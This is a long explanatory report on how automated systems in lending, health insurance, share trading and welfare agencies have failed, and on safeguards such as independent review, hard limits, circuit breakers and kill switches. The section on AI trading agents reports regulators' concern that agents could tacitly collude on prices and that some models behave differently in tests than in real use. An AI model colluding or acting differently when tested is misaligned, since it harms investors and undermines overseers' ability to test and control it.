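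Car lenders face a version of this too, since borrowers know more about their own jobs than the lender does. But a lender usually fits its model to people who accepted its loans, so the data already reflects their tendency to default. A company that starts making instant offers with a pricing model fitted to ordinary house sales has no comparable data on the sellers who accept such offers.

Zillow at least bore its own losses and could see them within months, which is why the experiment ended so quickly.

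### Predicting how long a patient needs care

An insurer may save money when it mistakenly ends a patient's care too early. The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in 2023, alleging that this happened through its use of a program called nH Predict, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The program projects how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. Both patients had been in Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of the public health scheme for older people.

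The plaintiffs allege that the program overrode doctors' decisions and led to wrongful denials. News reports often repeat their claim of a 90 percent error rate, which comes from the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, or about two in every 1,000 denied. People probably appeal when their case is strong, so the reversals are weak evidence about the other 998 denials, and the true error rate could be far below 90 percent, though still unacceptable.

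Another allegation is that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported this based on internal documents. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as a guide. For a projection of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours, and no forecast of one person's recovery is that precise. If the report is right, the target turned an estimate of what usually happens to similar patients into a limit for each patient.

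No court has decided whether any of this is true. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and of good faith continue, a ruling that depends on whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the insurer to hand over a wide range of documents in March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then moved the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can cover other patients. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) shows that, as of 17 August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence.

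Whatever the court finds, the insurer's ordinary records would be a poor way to discover mistakes. A lender finds out about a bad loan when the borrower defaults, but a patient who goes home too soon may fall, return to hospital or exhaust a relative who cares for them, and the insurer is likely to be billed only for the hospital stay.

### Effective challenge

American banks have a practice for finding such faults before they become expensive. In SR 11-7, a guidance letter issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve asked them to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who are independent enough to be objective, know enough to find a model's weaknesses, and have the influence to get it changed. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model, for example, lacks the incentive to find fault.

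The reviewers examine the model's assumptions and data, compare its predictions with what later happened, and keep checking once it is in use. They may also build a simpler model to see whether the complicated one is worth having. The guidance covered models a bank had bought as well as those it had built, so the bank had to check a model even if the supplier kept its workings secret.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still emphasises effective independent challenge, according to RegAlert's summary, *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies behind the guidance, said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in Reg Report's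 *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

According to the accounting firm KPMG, supervisors can still criticise a bank when poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They will not object to a departure from the guidance by itself. The change reduces paperwork for small banks, but a supervisor may have to wait for signs of actual danger before objecting to a weak review. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information about generative and agentic AI. The guidance leaves out both, so a bank that wants a language model to read loan applications has to design much of the review itself.

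Other businesses can use the same practice. A reviewer at Zillow could have looked up the later sale prices of houses whose owners had refused its offers. If those houses regularly sold for more than the model had predicted, while the ones Zillow bought sold for less, sellers were exploiting the model's errors. At a health insurer, a reviewer could take a random sample of patients whose care had ended on the projected day, ask doctors who had not seen the projection whether each patient was ready to leave, and check how many returned to hospital within a month.

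## Limit the damage from code that acts faster than people

An insurer can review a sample of last month's decisions and still correct many of them, but a stockbroker often can't reverse its trades, because its software may send hundreds of orders a second and other people rely on the trades that result. Nobody can review those orders one by one, so the broker has to decide in advance how much a fault could cost and what will stop it.

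### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer had ordered, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, traced the accident back nine years in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

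Knight's router split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the router, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled.

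In July 2012 Knight added a feature for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. To switch the feature on, its programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the Power Peg code. Technicians began installing it on the router's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, but one technician missed a server. Knight had no written rule that a second person should check the work, and nobody did.

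On 1 August, between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which never stopped because it no longer had a working counter. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order.

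Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so flagged orders set off Power Peg on those servers too. When the orders stopped after about 45 minutes, Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, in 74 others.

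### What each minute costs

The damage from a fault like this depends on how fast the losses grow and how long people take to react:

damage = loss per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute. The loss did not build up evenly, and it depended partly on the prices Knight got when it later closed its positions, but the average is good enough for comparing safeguards. At that rate, taking three minutes to find someone with the authority to disconnect the router would have cost the firm $30 million. Knight could have prevented the loss altogether by acting on the emails before 9:30.

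The unwanted holdings grew even faster, reaching $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, counting both purchases and sales, or about $2.5 million a second. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where they collected, which the router would have passed in less than a second at the average rate. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Knight's monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise automatic alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

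Knight lost about 7 cents for every dollar of unwanted shares it bought or sold. At that rate, it would have lost about $140,000 if the router had stopped at $2 million. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million. Better training might have saved Knight some minutes, but only an automatic limit could have stopped the router within seconds.

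An SEC rule had required brokers to have such limits since 2011. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so their review couldn't reveal that a control was missing. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in its first case under the rule.

### The difference between a warning and a hard limit

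Citigroup's London business had automatic limits on 2 May 2022, when one of its traders set out to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, each worth about $7,684. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, this created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

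The trader did check the size of the order. The box they looked at was supposed to show the number of units multiplied by the latest index price, but the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The box showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other boxes on the same screen showed the true value.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of large British banks, says 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once with one click. The soft block at the bottom of the list should have given the total value of the order, but the missing data had left it blank. The trader dismissed the soft blocks. A final window showed that about $196 billion of orders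 remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader entered them | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them in the order form | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them, because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after trading began | $163 billion |
| They sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

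The hard blocks and automatic suspensions stopped about 93 percent of the order by value, while the warnings the trader could dismiss stopped nothing. The trading algorithm also helped, because it was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. Citigroup lost $48 million in nearly 14 minutes, or about $3.5 million a minute.

People were slower to react. The trader noticed first, at 9:07, when a risk screen showed an unexpected figure, and managed to cancel the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the colleagues covering for them were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why European shares were falling. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team raised the problem 20 minutes after the order had been cancelled.

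A hard limit on the total value of an order would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the accident. London adopted the same limit eleven days after the accident. That limit is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so it would still let through many smaller mistakes. Warnings are useful for those, because an order for $500 million is unusual but may be what the client wants, whereas nobody needs to be able to approve one for $444 billion.

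Limits also need regular review. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price moved 5 percent from its level when the order arrived. Staff widened this to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which had criticised its trading controls repeatedly since 2018, fined it another £33.9 million.

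### The Flash Crash

Knight and Citigroup each caused their own accident, but on 6 May 2010 programs belonging to many firms drove American share prices down and back up within minutes, and most of the programs were working as their owners intended. This account comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets.

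That afternoon a mutual fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth $4.1 billion. The fund set the program to aim for 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The program sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken the fund more than five hours.

High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the fund's program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders resell the same contracts to one another until volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, even though no new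 buyer has arrived.

The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price soon recovered. CME, which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, according to a response reproduced on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). CME has an interest in that explanation, and one recovery can't prove it, but the timing is consistent with it.

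Individual shares had no such pause. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved abnormally, so that staff could check the data. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed many buyers at once, and some shares briefly traded for a penny.

Some people in the industry doubted the official account, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, complained that the report had impressive graphs but few convincing explanations. If the program kept to its 9 percent target, it accounted for only about one in eleven contracts traded. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton said there was "no one culprit", because bad news from Europe had unsettled the market and buyers were already scarce. American authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, and said that large orders he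 placed and then cancelled had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders.

These explanations are compatible, because a large sale does more harm in a nervous market with few buyers. The five-second pause did not require knowing which explanation was right.

### The safeguards and what they cost

A firm can begin by releasing new code in stages, with staff comparing its results on a small share of real cases with the old system's before extending it. Knight installed its new code in stages, but the exchange's new programme had not started, so the early stages could not test the feature on real orders. Staging takes time, and running two versions together is risky, as Knight's eighth server showed, so someone has to check which version each machine is running. These checks will be needed more often, because the Bank of England expects AI that finds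 security weaknesses to make financial firms update their software more frequently, according to the Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

Hard limits should apply before the code acts, both to each action and to the total. Suppose a benefits agency's program normally suspends about 100 payments a day, and the agency caps it at 300. If a fault causes the program to select 5,000 families for suspension one night, 4,700 of them keep their payments while someone investigates. The cap also delays correct suspensions when there is a good reason for an unusual number, such as a change in the law. A trading firm may lose a client if its limits block a large but genuine order.

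A limit should also be independent of the software it restrains. In 2021 Citigroup's staff asked to have some duplicate checks removed, and a bug switched off several more. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the router then repeated one client's order about 600 times a second, more than a million times in all. The staff monitoring it received no alerts because the bug had disabled the control that sent them, and an exchange was the first to notice the problem.

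Circuit breakers automatically stop a whole market or system when its results look abnormal. After the Flash Crash, American exchanges began halting trading in any share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). A halt traps people who need to sell, and the fear of being trapped can make others sell sooner. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused its share markets after a 5 percent fall and closed them for the day after 7 percent. The breaker closed them on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it.

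A kill switch stops a system at once, either by hand or automatically when the system crosses a limit. Staff need a manual one for faults that the other safeguards miss, and clear instructions about who may use it and when. Knight had no such instructions, so its staff tried to diagnose the fault when they should have stopped the router first. Stopping for a false alarm loses some business, and any stop can leave a job half done. For example, Citigroup's trader was selling shares to offset the risk of a client's trade, so cancelling everything left the bank exposed to that risk until someone placed the correct order.

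The agency therefore has to decide what its switch should do. Staff will hesitate, with good reason, to use a switch that stops all benefit payments. If the switch instead stops new suspensions and lets payments continue, a false alarm does little harm to claimants.

Staff should also rehearse by introducing a fault into a copy of the system and timing how long they take to notice it, decide what to do and stop it. Citigroup tested its trading systems separately but not the path of an order through all of them. Rehearsals take staff time and can go wrong. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster test with made-up data, and one desk mistakenly kept using the data when trading opened on Monday, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

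These drawbacks are worth accepting in trading because automation has benefits. The SEC's order against Knight and the FCA's notice on Citigroup both say that it has made trading faster and reduced costs for investors. Most public decisions gain much less from speed. The benefits agency could hold each night's suspensions until the next morning, when an employee checks the total and reads a few files, and the delay would hurt almost no one. Holding decisions overnight has smaller drawbacks than any of the other safeguards, but a stockbroker can rarely do it.

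### AI agents in the market

Conventional code caused all of these accidents. The Bank of England is now studying what could happen if firms let AI agents devise and carry out trades. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, discussed risks from AI models in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). In October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

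Hall gave a stronger warning in November 2026, saying that trading agents could collude, make prices swing more and threaten liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price), according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). In its own assessment that month, the committee considered what might happen when agents at different firms respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

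When firms' models respond similarly, their errors are more likely to coincide. Suppose ten firms each use a model that wrongly signals "sell" on one day in 100. If their errors are independent, five or more firms will wrongly sell on the same day about once in 40 million days. If all ten use the same model with the same data and instructions, all ten will wrongly sell on one day in 100. Real firms would fall between these extremes, since they may use the same model but give it different information and goals.

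Each firm's own limits would not prevent this. If 100 firms each had a limit of $50 million and each sold $41 million of shares in the same few minutes, together they would sell as much as the fund did in 2010, and none would break its limit. Collusion would be even harder to catch. Agents that learn from experience might learn that rival agents simply match any better price they offer customers, and so stop offering better prices without any agreement. Investors would then pay slightly more on every trade, which would not trip a circuit breaker.

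So far, these risks are hypothetical. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in June 2026 that firms were using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Traders may doubt that agents are ready to handle money, or they may be waiting for clearer rules. In the same speech, *Agents of change*, she called AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks her most immediate concern for financial stability. The Bank's July assessment also highlighted AI companies' debts and investors' borrowing to buy shares, which are dangers even if agents never trade.

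The Bank of England has been testing since at least April for herding, in which many traders buy or sell together, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It is working on simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. Researchers can identify these features by giving many simulated agents the same news, changing one feature at a time and counting how often the agents sell together.

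Such a test can compare designs, but it can't show how likely a crash is, because that depends on which agents real firms choose and how much money the firms give them. Breeden also cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. If trading agents do this, simulations and rehearsals will make them look safer than they are.

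Breeden thinks it is unrealistic for a person to oversee everything an agent does. The Bank and its partners are therefore considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Officials would struggle to work out within minutes which orders came from faulty models, so the trigger would need to be simple, such as a sudden fall in prices. A market-wide halt would also stop firms whose agents were working properly and trap investors who needed to sell. Regulators could make a halt less likely by asking firms in advance which models they use, to find out whether too many rely on the same one.

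## Benefits and care: what automation did

Knight Capital stopped its faulty router after 45 minutes. For more than four years, Australia's welfare agency used a faulty formula to calculate debts, and each wrong debt it collected looked like money saved. Most of the detailed evidence on automation in public services comes from the inquiries, audits and lawsuits that follow such failures. The failures had several causes, and a safeguard against one cause would often not have prevented a failure from another.

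### A wrong rule: Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they under-reported their wages. A person's benefit depended on her earnings in each fortnight, but the Department of Human Services worked from the tax office's annual figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the program divided a person's annual income by 26, compared the result with the earnings she had reported for each fortnight, and invited her to explain any shortfall. If she could not, the department demanded repayment.

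Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the next 13, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The program averages her annual income of A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. At A$1,000 it would fall by A$450, so the program calculates a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

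Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady wages. But people mostly claim benefits when their earnings fall, so the error usually went against them. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the public inquiry into the scheme, wrote on Austaxpolicy that it worked especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The program could have followed its specification perfectly and still produced these debts.

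*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest compensation, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government collected about A$751 million, partly by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

The government had warnings about the scheme's legality before approving it. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. By 3 March the proposal for cabinet said that no new law was needed and did not mention averaging. A cabinet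 committee approved it about three weeks later.

Outside checks did not stop the scheme either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal. It cleared the other four people it investigated. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the government kept using it until after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the method were unlawful.

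The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that the method broke social security law, often gave wrong results and caused suffering. The government has cancelled or refunded the debts. It also paid A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and in June 2026 the court approved up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for the people affected. Many people who made repayments can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving a loss. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

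A correct rule can also become wrong when the law changes. In 2022 Australia gave staff more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payments, but nobody updated the mostly automated system that handled these cases. The system wrongly froze payments for over two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

### Accusation without review: MiDAS

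The Robodebt letters demanded money. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, and for almost two years from October 2013 it did so without human review.

MiDAS compared claims with employers' records. When the two differed, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for an answer. Many claimants had found work by then and no longer checked the account. The system treated their silence as fraud, and the penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest. Claimants also had to repay the benefit itself, so someone who had received a disputed $1,000 owed more than $5,000, which the state could take from wages or tax refunds.

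A mismatch between records can show that a claimant received too much, but fraud also requires that she meant to deceive. An employer's typing error produces the same mismatch as a claimant's lie. MiDAS also spread people's earnings evenly over a period, the same error as in Robodebt but on a smaller scale.

*The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, reports that 93 percent of the system's flags were wrong and that the state paid $20 million. The percentage comes from the agency's review of about 22,000 fraud findings that the system had made alone, so it is the error rate among accusations, not among all claims. State officials later reported that about 44 percent of findings were wrong even when an employee had taken some part. The employees probably helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed.

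### Biased selection: the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a model helped choose which applications employees checked. From 2013 the tax authority gave applications a risk score and sent the riskiest to staff. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the country's data protection regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they couldn't tell a good reason for suspicion from a bad one.

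Most of the harm came from the repayment demands that followed. The authority often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small fault in the paperwork. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share of the nursery fees might have to repay €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. The demands pushed many families into serious debt, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Milder repayment rules would have greatly reduced the harm even with the biased model in place, whereas a fair model would only have spread the unjust demands more evenly.

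Biased selection also generates evidence that seems to justify it. Suppose 3 percent of parents in each of two groups of 10,000 have made a mistake on a form. If staff check 2,000 parents in the first group and 500 in the second, they will find about 60 mistakes in the first and 15 in the second, even if they judge every file fairly. If developers then train a new model on these results and count every unchecked form as correct, the model will rate the first group as four times riskier.

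Amsterdam tried to avoid all this with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications needed a closer look. An investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025. The city used 15 facts about each applicant, left out nationality, and chose a model whose workings people could understand. Tests on old cases still showed that the model wrongly flagged immigrants more often than others, so the developers reweighted the data until most of the gap was gone.

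In 2023 the city ran the model on new applications for three months. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding real problems. It also now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. Some of that reversal may have been chance, since the pilot was so short. But the city had wanted to investigate fewer innocent people, and the model wasn't doing that, so the city dropped it after spending about €500,000. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, and their choices may be biased too.

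### Bad data: British child benefit

British parents generally lose child benefit if they stay abroad for more than eight weeks. In 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, used Home Office travel records to find parents who had apparently left and not returned, and suspended their payments. HMRC was applying the correct rule to incomplete records. The Polish Express, relaying reports in the Guardian, describes a family who never boarded their flight because a child had an epileptic seizure at check-in. Another parent had gone abroad to collect her husband's remains, and the records did not show that she had come back.

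According to these press figures, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 parents. Of these, 17,048 were entitled to the payments, just over 1,100 were not, and more than 5,500 cases were still open. About 94 percent of the resolved suspensions were therefore wrong. The final error rate will probably be lower, because parents who really have emigrated are less likely to answer a letter. But even if none of the remaining parents qualify, 72 percent of the suspensions were wrong.

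HMRC had used a better method in its pilot, where it also checked payroll records, because someone who receives a British salary every month has probably not emigrated. It dropped that check to streamline the national scheme, then restored it after the complaints.

### No override: aged care in Australia

Assessors interview older Australians who need help at home and enter their answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm that sorts people into funding levels. Since November 2025, assessors have had to use the tool and have not been able to change its result. The eight levels are worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level can cost a person about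 A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

There is a reasonable argument for forbidding overrides, but it is weaker for the care tool than for bail. Overrides bring back the inconsistency that a formula removes, and they made most judges' bail decisions worse in the study by Angelova and colleagues. But the bail researchers could check their algorithm against what defendants later did. The care tool rests on experts' estimates of how much support people would need, and nobody has published evidence that its funding levels lead to good care. The tool may consistently set funding too low, so its consistency is a weak reason to trust it.

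iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the department had received 834 requests for internal review by July 2026. Like the UnitedHealth appeals, this figure cannot be used to calculate an error rate. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the department replied that the wrong results come from what assessors enter. This may be true in some cases, but an assessor who can see that a result is wrong still needs a way to correct it.

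In *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman told agencies to be willing to check automated decisions. In October 2026 he found that the department had run the aged-care system unreasonably, and he recommended changing the law so that assessors can override the tool. Government statements had given the impression that the trials and consultation concerned the current tool, when they concerned earlier versions, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports one family's complaint that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. It also notes that the Ombudsman did not measure the tool's clinical accuracy.

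Politicians are moving towards allowing a human override of the tool. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool among the problems that are often speeding up older people's decline. The Senate passed a bill requiring the tool to support assessors' professional judgment rather than replace it, but the lower house had not passed it by July. In November a Senate committee recommended letting clinicians override the tool, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Ministers have also promised an independent review of how assessments work, due in the first half of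 2027, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

### Where targeting has worked

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect only a small share of American workplaces. For some years it listed workplaces with high injury rates and chose at random which of those to inspect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used this random selection as an experiment in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* and found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent.

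The researchers then used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting those workplaces. It could have done nearly as well by inspecting the workplaces where the model predicted the most injuries. That is encouraging for other agencies, which can predict injuries from ordinary records but need something like OSHA's random selection of workplaces to learn what an inspection achieves.

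These gains are calculated from past inspections, and nobody has shown that they would occur in practice. Employers might report fewer injuries if they learned that the reports attracted inspectors. Still, the proposal avoids the worst features of the benefit systems. A safe employer flagged by mistake gets an inspection, and an inspector has to find a hazard before anyone pays a fine.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a risk score in actual use by teams that decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The researchers chose at random whether a team could see the score for a case. When teams could see it, fewer children later went to hospital with injuries. The teams did not just follow the score, and the researchers suggest that having it let them concentrate on other details of the report. This is one experiment in one place, but it measured harm to children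 rather than agreement with the model.

### Why failures are easier to document

A serious failure in a benefits system can lead to a lawsuit or public inquiry that forces the agency to hand over its documents. The Robodebt inquiry published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they agreed the first settlement. A system that pays people correctly and on time gives them no reason to sue, so it leaves little evidence beyond the agency's favourable account of itself in an annual report.

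Agencies often don't disclose that a system exists. Australia's information regulator looked at 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four publicly disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Good evidence of success also requires a comparison group, which few agencies set up. Human mistakes are underreported too, because careless refusals spread across many employees seldom lead to an inquiry.

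The list of scandals therefore can't show what share of automated systems fail. It is much better evidence of how they fail, because the inquiries traced the causes in detail.

### Three disputes in progress

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine learning model that selects which claims to review for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people. The department says its staff will make every decision and that reviews have already saved £1.7 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21 percent of reviews find a payment error and that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and foreign claimants.

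The 21 percent is the baseline the model should beat. If the model raised that share to 35 percent, 1,000 reviews would find 350 errors instead of 210, and 140 fewer people would go through a review that found no error. To find out whether the model does better, the department should also review a random sample of claims and publish both sets of results, counting wrong flags separately for each group. It can do this without revealing the selection criteria it wants to keep secret.

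Since January 2026, a US programme called WISeR has screened some treatments covered by Medicare, the public health scheme for older people, in six states. Contractors use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay. The government says that a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. The larger risk is that the contractors earn a share of the savings. A wrongful refusal that the patient accepts saves as much as a justified one, so someone with no stake in the savings should also check refusals.

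The dispute in South Africa is over a monthly grant of R370 (about $23) for people with almost no income. The social security agency checked applicants' bank accounts automatically and could treat any deposit as income, including a loan or money held for someone else. In January 2025 the High Court declared the regulations behind these checks unconstitutional. The Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the government's appeal on 25 August 2026, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

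The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022. The software cannot have caused the whole drop, because the government also tightened the income limit that year. But a deposit is a poor measure of income for people who survive by borrowing, and applicants could appeal only online.

### Who bears the error

A lender loses money on the bad loans its model approves, but when a benefits agency wrongly refuses a claim or demands repayment of a debt that doesn't exist, the claimant loses the money and the agency's accounts improve. So the DWP's £1.7 billion and the £350 million HMRC hoped to save over five years are useful figures only if somebody subtracts the payments people should have received.

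A lender also sees its bad loans within a few years, but a wrong debt stays hidden if the claimant pays it. Many claimants pay because they can't find payslips from years ago or assume the government must be right. Robodebt collected money from 381,000 people, and an analyst who counted each payment as proof of a valid debt would have wrongly concluded that the formula worked very well.

An agency has to recheck a sample of its refusals and debts, and report the wrong ones alongside the savings, to get the information that a lender gets automatically. Otherwise its managers see total savings rise and have no reason to look further.

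### What to check before launch

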